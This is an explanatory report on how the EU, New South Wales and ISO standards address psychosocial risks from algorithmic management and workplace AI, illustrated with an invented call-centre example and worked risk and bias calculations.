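The Commission had not published it by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters to demand a fair act, and it does not seem to have done so in the days since. The rally also gives reason to doubt that the act will include rules on psychosocial risks. EFBWW, the European construction workers' federation and one of the three federations that organised the rally, announced that it would judge the act by whether it contains binding rules on subcontracting and labour agencies. Its published demands do not mention stress or algorithms. If the Commission has to choose which rules to fight employers over, it could easily leave psychosocial risks to guidance.

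### General duties or specific ones

Unions and labour lawyers accept that employers already have to assess all risks, but they complain that a duty that exists only by interpretation and covers only "certain" psychosocial risks is hard to enforce. Protection also varies by country. EPRS contrasts statutory regimes in Belgium, Sweden and Finland with non-binding guidance in Ireland. Williams Jimenez adds that two Commission peer reviews found that some governments also consider the general duties insufficient. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025) report in *AI at Work* that the ETUC has called for a directive on algorithmic systems in the workplace, and that a Commission survey found overwhelming support among workers for rules on AI at work.

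Some of the best evidence on this side comes from managers, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, which Parliament's resolution cites. Although 60% of the managers thought algorithmic management improved their own decisions, nearly two-thirds had some concern about the tools they used. These concerns included unclear responsibility for wrong decisions (28%) and inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health (27%).

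Employers' federations answer that the law already covers the problem, because the Framework Directive and the GDPR both require employers to assess high-risk monitoring. In *AI at work*, Teknologiateollisuus, which represents Finnish technology employers, adds that companies using AI must also comply with the AI Act. Another law could require employers to assess the same rota software again under a different heading. According to Erne, BusinessEurope and other federations wanted Parliament to remove every reference to new EU legislation from the October text. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök explains that the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise wants simpler rules and respect for national labour market models. Swedish employers and unions settle much of this between themselves, and a detailed EU law could disrupt an arrangement that works.

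Cost is a fair concern for small firms. Parliament's resolution reports that 64% of small and medium-sized companies in the single market see regulation or administrative burdens as their biggest problem. Parliament asked the Commission to assess how any proposal would affect competitiveness and small firms, and to avoid overlap with existing law.

Teknologiateollisuus also objects that the directive does not properly define algorithmic management and that it covers systems without AI. The first objection is partly right, because the directive defines the two categories of system but not the term itself. The second is correct, but the broader coverage is useful for assessing health, because a tight delivery window exhausts couriers in the same way whether a neural network or a spreadsheet sets it. EU-OSHA's usual term, "AI-based worker management", would exclude the spreadsheet.

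The Amazon cases support arguments on both sides. In 2020, French judges made the company redo its risk assessment and include psychosocial risks, without any new EU law. But the French Labour Code explicitly mentions mental health and the Framework Directive does not, so the case also supports the argument for specific wording. The later dispute over Amazon's scanners weakens the objection that new duties would duplicate existing ones, because years of privacy proceedings produced no public assessment of how the scanner thresholds affect workers' health.

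Specific wording does not guarantee healthier workers, however. Japan passed a very specific law, and employers ran the surveys and changed little. Article 12 is better designed because it obliges platforms to act on what they find and bans some uses regardless of the assessment's results. If the Commission extends only the duty to evaluate, it will be repeating Japan's approach. The most useful additions to the general duty would be a requirement to assess software before it goes live and again after each significant change, and a right for workers and inspectors to see the assessment. This would cost little at the 43% of EU workplaces that already include digital technologies in their risk assessments. A firm of twelve people with a rota app might need an afternoon. Most of the cost would fall on employers that have not been assessing their software, many of which are probably already in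 breach of the general duty.

### Consulting workers about new software

Both the directive and Parliament's plan depend heavily on consultation, but employers and workers give different accounts of how much staff are told. In the survey that Parliament cites, more than half of employers and managers said they had informed staff about digital technologies at work. Fewer than half of workers said their employer had done so, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation covering benefits, drawbacks and their rights. Some of the gap may be due to workers forgetting what they were told or not opening a notice on the intranet. Either way, a company's own record that it informed its workforce is poor evidence that workers understood the information.

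Parliament also says that regular consultation makes workers more willing to accept new technology and helps employers deal with risks. This is plausible, and unions and employers both have reasons to want it to be true, but the evidence on health is mixed. In the Japanese trials, programmes in which staff helped choose the changes sometimes improved support or reduced depressive symptoms. EU-OSHA's *Worker participation and representation* (2025) examines how workers' representatives can help identify and reduce the psychosocial risks of AI-based management, a more modest aim than showing that consultation improves health or profits.

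The more modest aim is enough reason to ask couriers. The company could have worked out the 25.7 km/h from a map and a stopwatch, but only if it knew about the four minutes at the restaurant counter. Its software may well have recorded those minutes as riding time, and any courier could have corrected the figure before the new window went live.

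## New South Wales: an AI safety scorecard and a new legal duty

The Australian state of New South Wales has a scorecard for rating the health risks of a workplace AI project and a law on software that manages work. Researchers published the scorecard in 2021 with state government funding. The state parliament passed the law in February 2026, and it covers many of the self-employed couriers whom Article 12 of the EU directive leaves out. The law does not mention the scorecard, and its main duties had not taken effect by June 2026.

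### Building the scorecard

*Ethical use of artificial intelligence in the workplace* (Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues, 2021) combines two existing frameworks. One is the Australian government's eight ethics principles for AI, which include fairness, privacy and accountability. The other is the AI Canvas, a University of Toronto planning tool that divides an AI project into seven stages. Crossing every principle with every stage would give 56 boxes, more than most managers would fill in. After feedback from the people they consulted, the researchers reduced this to nine boxes by merging the principles into three groups (human condition, worker safety and oversight) and the stages into three steps (ideation, development and application).

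A safety officer cannot learn what to look for in a call centre from ethics principles written for society as a whole, so the researchers added ordinary workplace hazards and the features of good work design listed by Safe Work Australia. This national body drafts model safety laws for the states to adopt and is separate from SafeWork NSW, the state regulator.

For *Preparing to work with artificial intelligence*, Cebulla, Szpak and Knight (2023) interviewed 30 experts in data science, technology and workplace safety, and 12 people from nine organisations that used AI or were preparing to. They also ran online workshops, including one or more with 12 safety inspectors.

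Cebulla and colleagues found little sign that the organisations had planned for effects beyond the change they were trying to make, and possible harm to workers typically came up when the AI was already in use. The sample is small, but organisations willing to discuss safety with researchers are probably more careful than most. Addressing harm late is also expensive, because by then the employer has signed the contract and built its staffing around the tool.

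The people consulted thought AI was more likely to harm workers psychologically than physically, although a faster pace can also cause injuries, for example when a courier has to ride at 25.7 km/h. They also worried that AI tools could put a barrier between workers and managers. If software assigns the work, workers may no longer talk to a manager each day and have the chance to say that their workload is too heavy.

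### Rating one risk

Cebulla and colleagues mention a call centre where agents must follow a script written by AI, which can leave them demotivated and more often absent. The invented support centre has a milder version of this, where agents must justify ignoring suggested replies. The questions below, also invented, show how one row of the scorecard could apply to the suggested-reply tool.

| Group | Ideation | Development | Application |
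|---|---|---|---|
| Human condition | Do experienced agents need suggested replies, or only newcomers? | Did agents with different levels of experience try the tool before launch? | Do agents have less say over how they answer callers? |

The concern about losing control over one's own work takes a different form at each stage. During ideation, the company can still decide to buy the tool only for newcomers, but by the application stage it has to reverse a decision it has already made.

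The scorecard then asks for a risk rating, based on how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The researchers adapted their rating system partly from one by SafeWork NSW. Many safety officers use a five-point scale for each and multiply the two, and the arithmetic for the third box might look like this:

likelihood 4 (likely) × consequence 3 (moderate) = 12 out of 25

If prompts appeared only when an agent asked for one, the safety officer might lower the likelihood to 2, and the rating would fall to 6. The risk would not necessarily have halved, because the points only rank levels from less to more, and "likely" may not be twice as probable as "unlikely". The rating also leaves out how many people are exposed, so a tool that bothers five agents can score the same as one that bothers 200.

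Unlike the Copenhagen questionnaire, the scorecard works before launch, when there is nothing to survey, but it gives a judgment rather than a measurement. The manager who bought the tool might score a risk 2 × 2 = 4, while a staff representative might score it 5 × 3 = 15. The employer could treat that gap as a finding and ask both people what they expect to happen on an ordinary workday.

### What nobody has tested

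Consultations can show that safety inspectors understand the questions and find them relevant, but not that the ratings are right. Cebulla and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and claim only that a systematic assessment may make organisations more alert to risks.

The cheapest missing test is whether two trained people give the same rating. Suppose two safety officers separately rate 30 AI tools and agree on whether the risk is high for 21 of them, or 70%. If each calls half the tools high-risk, they would agree on 50% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes this into account:

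kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.40, an assessment's outcome would depend a good deal on who carried it out.

A harder test is whether tools with high risk ratings later do more harm. Researchers could collect scorecards from 40 employers before launch, survey the workers a year later, and check whether their influence at work had fallen most where the ratings were worst. Even a scorecard that predicts well might not change what employers buy, and the Japanese stress check gives reason for doubt. To find out, researchers would have to give the scorecard to only some firms and compare the tools the two groups bought.

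### The Act's definition and duties

Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*, a law firm's account, traces the duty to a 2022 parliamentary committee report, which recommended that the government consider regulating the allocation of work by algorithms and apps. The Greens proposed a duty in June 2025, but parliament rejected it. The government included one in a workers' compensation bill that August, and parliament removed it. A separate bill followed in November 2025 and passed on 12 February 2026. According to NSW Parliament's official record, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025), both houses amended the bill, so early descriptions of it are unreliable.

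The Act's definition of a digital work system covers online platforms, algorithms, AI and any other automation. The August 2025 version also included "software", which was dropped to exclude email and messaging. This only partly works, because an email program that sorts a shared inbox and assigns the messages to staff uses an algorithm. One advantage of the broad definition is that it covers simple time thresholds, as the EU directive does, whether or not they are AI.

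The duties apply to any "person conducting a business or undertaking", a term in Australian safety law that is wider than "employer". SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that the main duty of care covers workers whose activities the business influences or directs. The operator of a delivery app can therefore owe the same duty to a self-employed courier as to an employed one.

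The Act adds to that main duty in section 19 of the state's safety law. A business must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A new section 21A repeats this duty for the use of these systems to allocate work, and lists four risks the business must consider. The examples below come mainly from HWL Ebsworth's *New South Wales becomes first Australian state to regulate the work health*, another law firm's guide. The Act does not specify any evidence, so the last column is only a suggestion.

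| Risk in section 21A | Example | Evidence a business could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive or unreasonable workloads | A rostering tool that ignores fatigue or breaks | Hours, gaps between tasks, questionnaire scores for work pace |
| Excessive or unreasonable metrics | Live targets that push workers to neglect safety | How many people miss the target, and what the others skip in order to meet it |
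| Excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance | Keystroke logging, location or biometric tracking | What managers can see, how often they use it, and whether workers feel free to pause |
| Unlawful discriminatory practices or decisions | Software that gives carers or older workers fewer shifts | Shifts offered, compared by age, sex and caring duties |

The fourth risk became narrower on its way through parliament. The 2022 committee wanted a "fair and equitable distribution of work". The bill as introduced listed discriminatory practices instead, and the lower house added the word "unlawful". Routing software that sends nearly all the angry callers to the best agents is unfair to those agents, but it is probably not unlawful discrimination. If it makes their workload excessive, the business would have to deal with it as a workload risk.

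Another gap in the wording is that section 21A only tests whether "the allocation of work" creates each of the four risks. This is the test in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), as passed by the lower house, and in law firms' summaries of the final Act. At the support centre, section 21A clearly covers the call assignment, but it covers the tone score only if the score affects which calls or shifts an agent gets. It doesn't cover the suggested replies, because they don't allocate work. The tone score and suggested replies still fall under the addition to section 19, which covers any use of a digital work system but doesn't list risks to consider. An employer who uses section 21A as a checklist could therefore miss the loss of control that the support centre's survey found. ISO 45003's hazard groups would be a better checklist, since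 they include too little influence over work and unused skills.

No one knows yet what "excessive or unreasonable" means in practice. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* suggests employers start with existing codes of practice on psychosocial hazards and fatigue. Those may help with hours and breaks but are unlikely to specify whether 60 calls a shift is too many. The usual penalties for safety offences will apply, up to about A$11.15 million for a business that commits the most serious category of offence.

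### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act was not in force in June 2026. It received assent, the formal approval that makes a bill law, on 18 February 2026, but only three provisions started then. They let SafeWork NSW write guidelines on how union officials may inspect digital systems. The rest starts on a date the government must proclaim.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the main duties have to wait for the guidelines. Holding Redlich's *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026) says that only the inspection power does, while Mallesons reads the Act as delaying most of the changes until at least a month after SafeWork NSW issues the guidelines. SafeWork NSW is more likely to be right, since it has to carry out the Act. Its *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says that "all other provisions", including the inspection power, can start no sooner than one month after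 the guidelines are published. NSW Liberals' *Minns Labor Government grant unions access to businesses' digital systems* (2026) supports this, listing the delay among the amendments the opposition won. Holding Redlich's article may rest partly on an earlier draft, since it describes the Act as still awaiting assent and then gives the date of assent.

The main duties cannot begin until a month after SafeWork NSW publishes the guidelines, and the government must also set a start date. SafeWork NSW planned two rounds of targeted consultation, then four to six weeks of public comment on a draft. Even if it published the final guidelines the day after a four-week comment period, the duties would start about two months after the draft's release at the earliest.

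The opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the state election due in March 2027. For the duties to start before the election, the draft would have to appear by late January.

### Whether a special duty adds anything

Almost everyone agrees that the old law already covered these risks. Mallesons argues that the existing duty was broad enough to make a new one unnecessary, and Hamilton Locke argues that it had always covered these risks. The government does not really dispute this. Its treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, told parliament that the bill would put the point "beyond doubt". In a speech, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025*, government member of parliament Hagarty (2026) called the bill merely an extension of existing provisions. The European argument over Article 12 is similar.

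Safe Work Australia, by contrast, published guidance on AI and digital technologies on 23 July 2026 that Thomsons' *AI at work: workplace health and safety regulation catching up with impacts on workers* describes as making clear that existing safety duties already apply. Businesses are to manage AI tools like any other hazard and consult workers throughout. This avoids arguments about definitions, because an employer whose call agents are exhausted has to act whether the cause is an algorithm, a supervisor or understaffing.

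The guidance also calls for designers to give the businesses that use their products information about risks. Section 21A has nothing like this, and it may be the most useful idea in either document. Only the vendor of the support centre's tool knows how the routing software classifies an agent as good with angry callers, what the default gap between calls is, and whether anyone tested the prompts on experienced staff. With that information, the centre could have filled in the early boxes of a scorecard before signing. But the vendor cannot do the whole assessment, because it does not know that the centre will set a target of 60 calls.

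Critics of the Act have a stronger argument than duplication. HWL Ebsworth reports a concern that treating digital systems as a separate category will draw attention away from the usual causes of poor mental health at work, such as staffing levels, targets and managers' behaviour. An employer could audit all its algorithms without investigating why its sickness rate is so high. The responsible minister, Sophie Cotsis, came close to making the same argument when she told parliament that harm comes from how businesses design, deploy and manage these systems, not from the technology itself.

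The government's reply is mostly about gig work. The NSW Government's *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age* cites workers who told inquiries that apps had penalised them for taking breaks or refusing an unsafe route, and more than 366 incidents involving food delivery riders, seven of them fatal. These are good reasons to worry about delivery work but weak evidence for this particular law, because the government does not say how many of the incidents were linked to an algorithm, or how many would have happened to any cyclist in Sydney at dinner time.

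The new duty repeats an existing one, but it can still be useful if people were ignoring the original, and the nine organisations behind the scorecard suggest that some were. A manager can more easily put "consider whether the software creates excessive workloads" on an agenda than "ensure health and safety". An employer could also no longer argue that the app made the decision. But section 21A does not require a written record of what the business considered, and HWL Ebsworth expects uncertainty over which documents will prove compliance. If businesses consider the risks but change nothing, the duty will resemble Japan's stress check, except that it does not include a survey.

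National law may overtake the state's. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from Australia's main union federation, reports that a review of the model safety laws in October 2026 called for a national strategy on AI. The strategy would address surveillance, the allocation and intensity of work, and workers' loss of control. Section 21A does not cover loss of control. The strategy would not itself change the law, but if the model laws come to cover substantially the same matters as the Act, the state's minister must review the Act against them. A separate review of whether the Act has done any harm is due after its first year.

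### Who may inspect a system

Most of the anger about the Act concerned a new power for union officials. The Industrial Relations Commission, the New South Wales workplace tribunal, issues permits that let named officials enter a workplace to investigate a suspected breach of safety law. When the new power starts, a permit holder will be able to require the business to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system relevant to the suspected breach.

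Business groups fear that this will open internal emails, payroll and personnel files to unions. The opposition called the power "unprecedented" and voted against the bill. However, SafeWork NSW points out that permit holders could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including digital ones. Only the duty to help them is new. This small legal change has a large practical effect, because an official who is allowed to inspect a rostering program can learn almost nothing without a login or anyone to explain the screen.

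The Act limits the power in several ways:

- The system must be relevant to a suspected breach. Mookhey told parliament that officials "cannot go on a fishing expedition".
- The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice.
- The business does not have to help if doing so would break a federal or state law.
- The official must follow SafeWork NSW's guidelines, which may cover only certain kinds of work or workplace.

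Where the guidelines do not yet apply, the last limit probably means that an official could still ask to inspect digital systems but could not insist on help. Mallesons reads it as keeping officials from entering to inspect those systems, which seems too strong given SafeWork NSW's account of the existing right.

A business that refuses without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to A$66,770, and an individual up to A$13,310. If the two sides disagree, a SafeWork NSW inspector can try to settle the matter, or the Commission can decide it.

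Lander & Rogers' *NSW's new digital work systems laws* (2026) raises the more practical objections. Officials may need little evidence to suspect a breach, a single system may hold confidential data or run across several countries with different privacy laws, and 48 hours is not long to sort this out. The exception for conflicting laws helps with some of these problems, but it does not obviously cover a confidentiality clause in the vendor's contract, since that is not a law. The guidelines should settle whether such a clause is a reasonable excuse, because if it is, any vendor could deny officials access to its product by adding one to its standard terms.

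Much of the conflict disappears once the request is specific. Suppose an official suspects that call assignment is overloading agents at the support centre. The official needs to see the gap between calls, the routing rule for angry callers, the target and the call volumes by team, but not recordings, emails or any one agent's tone scores. A manager could show the relevant information on a screen in an hour. According to the minister's speech introducing the bill, explaining how the system works would also count as assistance.

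The notice period creates a problem for the other side, because software settings are easy to change before a visit. A noisy press will still be noisy in two days, but a supervisor can, within a minute, change the gap between calls from 3 seconds to 30, then change it back after the visit. The guidelines could prevent this by requiring a business to keep its settings and logs unchanged once it receives notice. An employer with a version log, like the one the support centre wrote into its contract, would already have a record of any change.

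The written account that the EU directive gives platform workers' representatives is better for preventing harm, because they receive it before a change and don't have to suspect a problem first. But it describes what the system is supposed to do. The courier company's account would presumably have listed the 12-minute window but not the four minutes spent waiting at the counter. An official who can go through the logs with a courier might find that wait.

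## The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42005

Two assessments from the AI field matter most to employers in Europe. Article 27 of the EU AI Act will make the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) compulsory for some organisations from 2 December 2027. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is a voluntary international standard. Most private employers will not have to use either, even when they use software that the Act classes as high-risk because it manages workers. An employer that used them anyway could find out whether an AI tool serves some callers worse than others, which a staff survey would not show. The assessments would not show how much harder the tool had made the agents' work.

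### When workplace software is high-risk

The Act sets stricter rules for the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, which include employment. The employment entry covers hiring software, as well as systems that affect promotion or dismissal, assign tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate people at work. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* summarises the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as tools that allocate work, determine pay, assess performance or monitor behaviour. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, for example by evaluating their performance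 or reliability.

The hypothetical support centre's routing software is high-risk because it uses agents' past behaviour to decide who gets the angry callers. A simpler program that gives the next call to whoever has been free longest probably is not, even if it leaves only three seconds between calls. But back-to-back calls were one of the two most likely reasons the agents lost influence over their work. The Act classifies software by how it treats individuals, which makes sense for finding unfairness but is poorly suited to finding overwork.

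The suggested replies are also outside the high-risk rules as long as they only help with the call. If supervisors began ranking agents by how many prompts they dismissed, they would be using the feature to evaluate performance, and it would probably become high-risk.

### Informing workers and overseeing the system

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. Article 26 only requires the employer to inform them, but safety law separately requires consultation on new technology. The employer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or rights. This right would help a call-centre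 agent who lost a promotion over a score, but probably not one who only got too many angry callers.

Employers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override it and stop it.

Oversight can become a psychosocial hazard. At the original target of 60 calls a shift, the 200 agents with the tool handle 12,000 calls a day. A supervisor who checked every assignment during a seven-and-a-half-hour shift would have 2.25 seconds for each (27,000 ÷ 12,000). To provide useful oversight, the supervisor would therefore need to look for patterns, such as which agents get the angry callers, and have the power to change the routing rule. The Act sets no limit on how many decisions an employer may ask one person to check.

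### The ban on reading workers' emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, defines this as personal data from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban therefore covers software that infers boredom from an agent's voice, but probably not software that infers it from a written transcript, although agents would have just as much reason to fake enthusiasm in both cases.

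A vendor would find it hard to argue that its tone score measures only volume or speed if the score rises when agents sound cheerful. The Act's preamble allows systems to detect a raised voice, provided nobody uses this to infer an emotion. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices, a call centre may not track its agents' anger by voice, but it may use such software for personal training if the results never reach the people responsible for HR and have no effect on the working relationship. It is unclear whether the support centre could lawfully show supervisors team averages in the EU, so removing the score would be safer.

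The guidelines also interpret the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Monitoring general stress levels or detecting burnout does not qualify, so an employer cannot replace its staff survey with microphones and cameras that estimate employees' stress.

### Who must carry out the rights assessment

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out the assessment for nearly every kind of system in Annex III. It requires the same of organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Being an employer does not in itself create the duty, so a public hospital must assess software that ranks nurses for shifts, while a supermarket chain can use the same software on its cashiers without an assessment. On the usual reading, a bank must assess its credit scoring but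 not the system that monitors its own call agents.

The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. The list is not exhaustive, but a private company that sells home broadband very likely does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

There is a case for this limit, since patients and benefit claimants often cannot go elsewhere, whereas workers already have safety law and sometimes unions, and the Act lets countries keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. But Amazon's French warehouses show how little of an employer's safety assessment the public may see. A separate duty on employers would have given a regulator some of that information.

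If the support centre carried out the assessment voluntarily, it would have to cover six points. The entries are invented.

| Article 27 requires | What the centre might write |
|---|---|
| The processes in which it will use the system | Choosing an agent for each call and suggesting replies |
| The period and frequency of use | Every call, every day, with no end date |
| The categories of people its use is likely to affect | 200 agents; callers, including those with strong accents or hearing loss |
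| The specific risks of harm to them | Wrong answers for some callers; unfair distribution of calls; stress |
| Human oversight | A supervisor who can change the routing; agents who can ignore prompts |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A complaints line, a monthly review and the power to switch off the routing |

The period and frequency describe the system's use, not each worker's exposure. "Every call, every day" applies equally to an agent who works 15 hours a week and one who works 40, and to a newcomer who likes the prompts and a veteran who handles all the shouting callers. The last point covers what happens after harm has occurred, whereas safety law puts removing the hazard first. The provider does have a separate duty to reduce risks in the system's design.

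The consultation provisions are also weaker than under safety law. Under the recital, organisations "could" involve representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society groups. Organisations must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. But Article 27 is not on the Act's list of duties that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so each country sets the penalty.

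Article 27 does not specify how to rate a risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded researchers, though it is not official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates each right on four levels of likelihood and four of severity, without numeric scores or averages. The ban on averaging is a good rule. If the centre rated discrimination against callers 4 out of 4, agents' working conditions 2, and privacy and free expression 1 each, the average would be 2, which would hide the high rating for discrimination. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free program from the Catalan data protection authority that also rates each affected right separately.

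### Later dates and a draft template

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring workers' emotions |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system analyses them; originally also the high-risk duties |
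| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including employment, and Article 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Many private employers may escape the duties for longer. High-risk systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. If the vendor has lawfully sold even one copy by then, later copies of the same model are exempt too. The support centre's tool dates from 2025, so its agents could work under it for years without gaining the right to be informed. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, although most AI products change so often that it may not last. The version log that the centre wrote into its contract would help show when the exemption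 ended. The ban on inferring emotions applies regardless of a system's age.

The omnibus also relaxed the training duty. Employers used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Under the omnibus, an organisation can also copy parts of its data protection impact assessment into its rights assessment, or refer to them. This saves work, but it could carry over the weak treatment of stress in privacy reviews.

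There is no final official template yet. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft on 16 November 2026, written with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The draft follows the six points of Article 27 and is open for public comment until 15 January 2027. Organisations required to do the assessment will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. Until then, they can use independent guidance, such as a guide meant to make the assessment more than a formality, described in CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

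Unions object more strongly to another change, which removed machinery from the rules that apply directly to high-risk AI. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent protections into machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, and which leaves no record that would let the driver or a safety representative work out why. Besides the danger of a collision, the driver faces a psychosocial hazard, because they may be blamed for the machine's unexplained failure.

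### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

ISO/IEC 42005 is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It relates to ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, much as ISO 45003 relates to ISO 45001. ISO (2025) recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design and development to monitoring after launch, and updating the assessment as needed. Article 27 is narrower and applies to an organisation's first use of a system.

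Each organisation decides who is responsible, who approves the result and when an assessment is due, and sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. For example, the support centre could class any software that influences pay or shifts as a sensitive use and require approval from a director and the staff representatives.

The documentation covers the system's purpose, with its intended and unintended uses, the origin and quality of its data, its algorithms and models, and the places and languages in which it will operate. It then identifies the people directly affected and other interested parties, the benefits and harms, possible failures and misuse, and the measures to address them. The standard is about effects on individuals, groups and society, so a record for the support centre might include these invented entries:

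| Affected | Benefits | Harms | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | New agents find answers faster | Experienced agents lose control over their calls | Show prompts only on request |
| Groups | Callers who prefer writing get a summary | Callers with strong accents get more wrong answers | Test the prompts on varied speakers |
| Society | People spend less time on hold | Towns that rely on call centres lose entry-level jobs | Retrain staff for other work |

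Recording benefits is useful because a company that lists only harms will struggle to explain why it bought the tool. But a manager could then treat shorter waits for callers as making up for agents' exhaustion, even though the agents gain nothing from them. Recording the effects on each group separately makes this trade-off harder to hide.

The standard's introduction mentions work twice. It lists the automation of difficult or dangerous jobs among AI's promised benefits, and unwanted reductions in the workforce among the concerns. It does not mention what happens to the jobs that remain, which is the main focus of a psychosocial assessment.

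### What both assessments find at the support centre

The staff survey covered 400 agents and no callers. Both assessments include callers, who make 12,000 calls a day and are by far the largest group the tool affects.

Suppose the centre reviews a random sample of 1,000 calls, of which 100 are from people with strong accents. The tool suggests a wrong reply in 54 of the other 900 calls and in 15 of those 100:

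wrong replies, other callers = 54 ÷ 900 = 6%

wrong replies, strong accents = 15 ÷ 100 = 15%

The overall rate of 6.9% looks tolerable, but callers with strong accents get wrong suggestions two and a half times as often. The gap is 9 percentage points, and because the second group is small, its margin of error is wide:

standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.037

95% interval = 9 ± 7.2 ≈ 2 to 16 points

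If the sample is typical, about 1,200 calls a day come from people with strong accents, and the gap means 108 extra wrong suggestions on those calls. Some agents will notice and correct these, but newcomers are the most likely to read them out. An agent answering a staff survey can report that the prompts are unreliable without knowing that the errors are more common for callers with strong accents.

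Checking for this bias raises a privacy problem, because an accent can reveal ethnic origin, which EU law treats as sensitive. The omnibus lets employers process sensitive data to find and correct harmful bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also delete the sensitive data afterwards. The centre should therefore start with test calls from volunteers.

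Asking about data may also explain a survey result. The vendor might have trained the routing software on calls from a company where long-serving agents handled all the complaints. The software would then have learned to associate complaints with long-serving agents, which would help explain why the centre's own long-serving agents now get them. The centre could fix this by changing the training data, but with only the survey, it might have offered those agents a course on dealing with difficult people.

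To assess misuse, the centre would have to consider uses that the vendor did not intend but could foresee from ordinary human behaviour. Supervisors might treat dismissed prompts as a sign of a bad attitude, or a manager might use the routing software's assessment of who is good with customers to choose whom to make redundant. Agents cannot report these uses at launch because neither has happened yet.

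Callers' rights also complicate one of the centre's control measures, the limit on angry callers per agent. To apply the limit, the software has to identify angry callers, and if it does this from their voices, it is an emotion recognition system. The workplace ban does not protect callers, but the system is high-risk, and since August 2026 the company has had to tell callers about it. The measure protects agents but makes the service more intrusive for the public. The centre could avoid this conflict by letting agents press a button after a bad call to take a few easier ones, which would need no voice analysis and would return some control to the agents.

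### What neither assessment measures

Both assessments can cover overwork. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the basis for Article 27, gives every worker the right to conditions that respect their health, safety and dignity, and ISO's record can include any kind of harm. It is harder to find out how large the harm is. An assessor could rate the agents' loss of control as moderate after reading the vendor's manual. The survey provided an estimate of its size and identified two functions as the likely cause. The centre needed that detail to justify paying for pauses between calls.

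Neither assessment requires a baseline, which nobody can collect after the launch. The centre could show in 2026 that influence had fallen only because it had the September 2025 survey. Organisations must update an Article 27 assessment only when they consider that something in it has changed, and managers can easily miss a gradual rise in workload, particularly if the number of calls answered is going up. ISO's guidance includes monitoring and review, so the centre could put its repeat survey there, but a firm could also follow the guidance by just checking each year that the document is still accurate.

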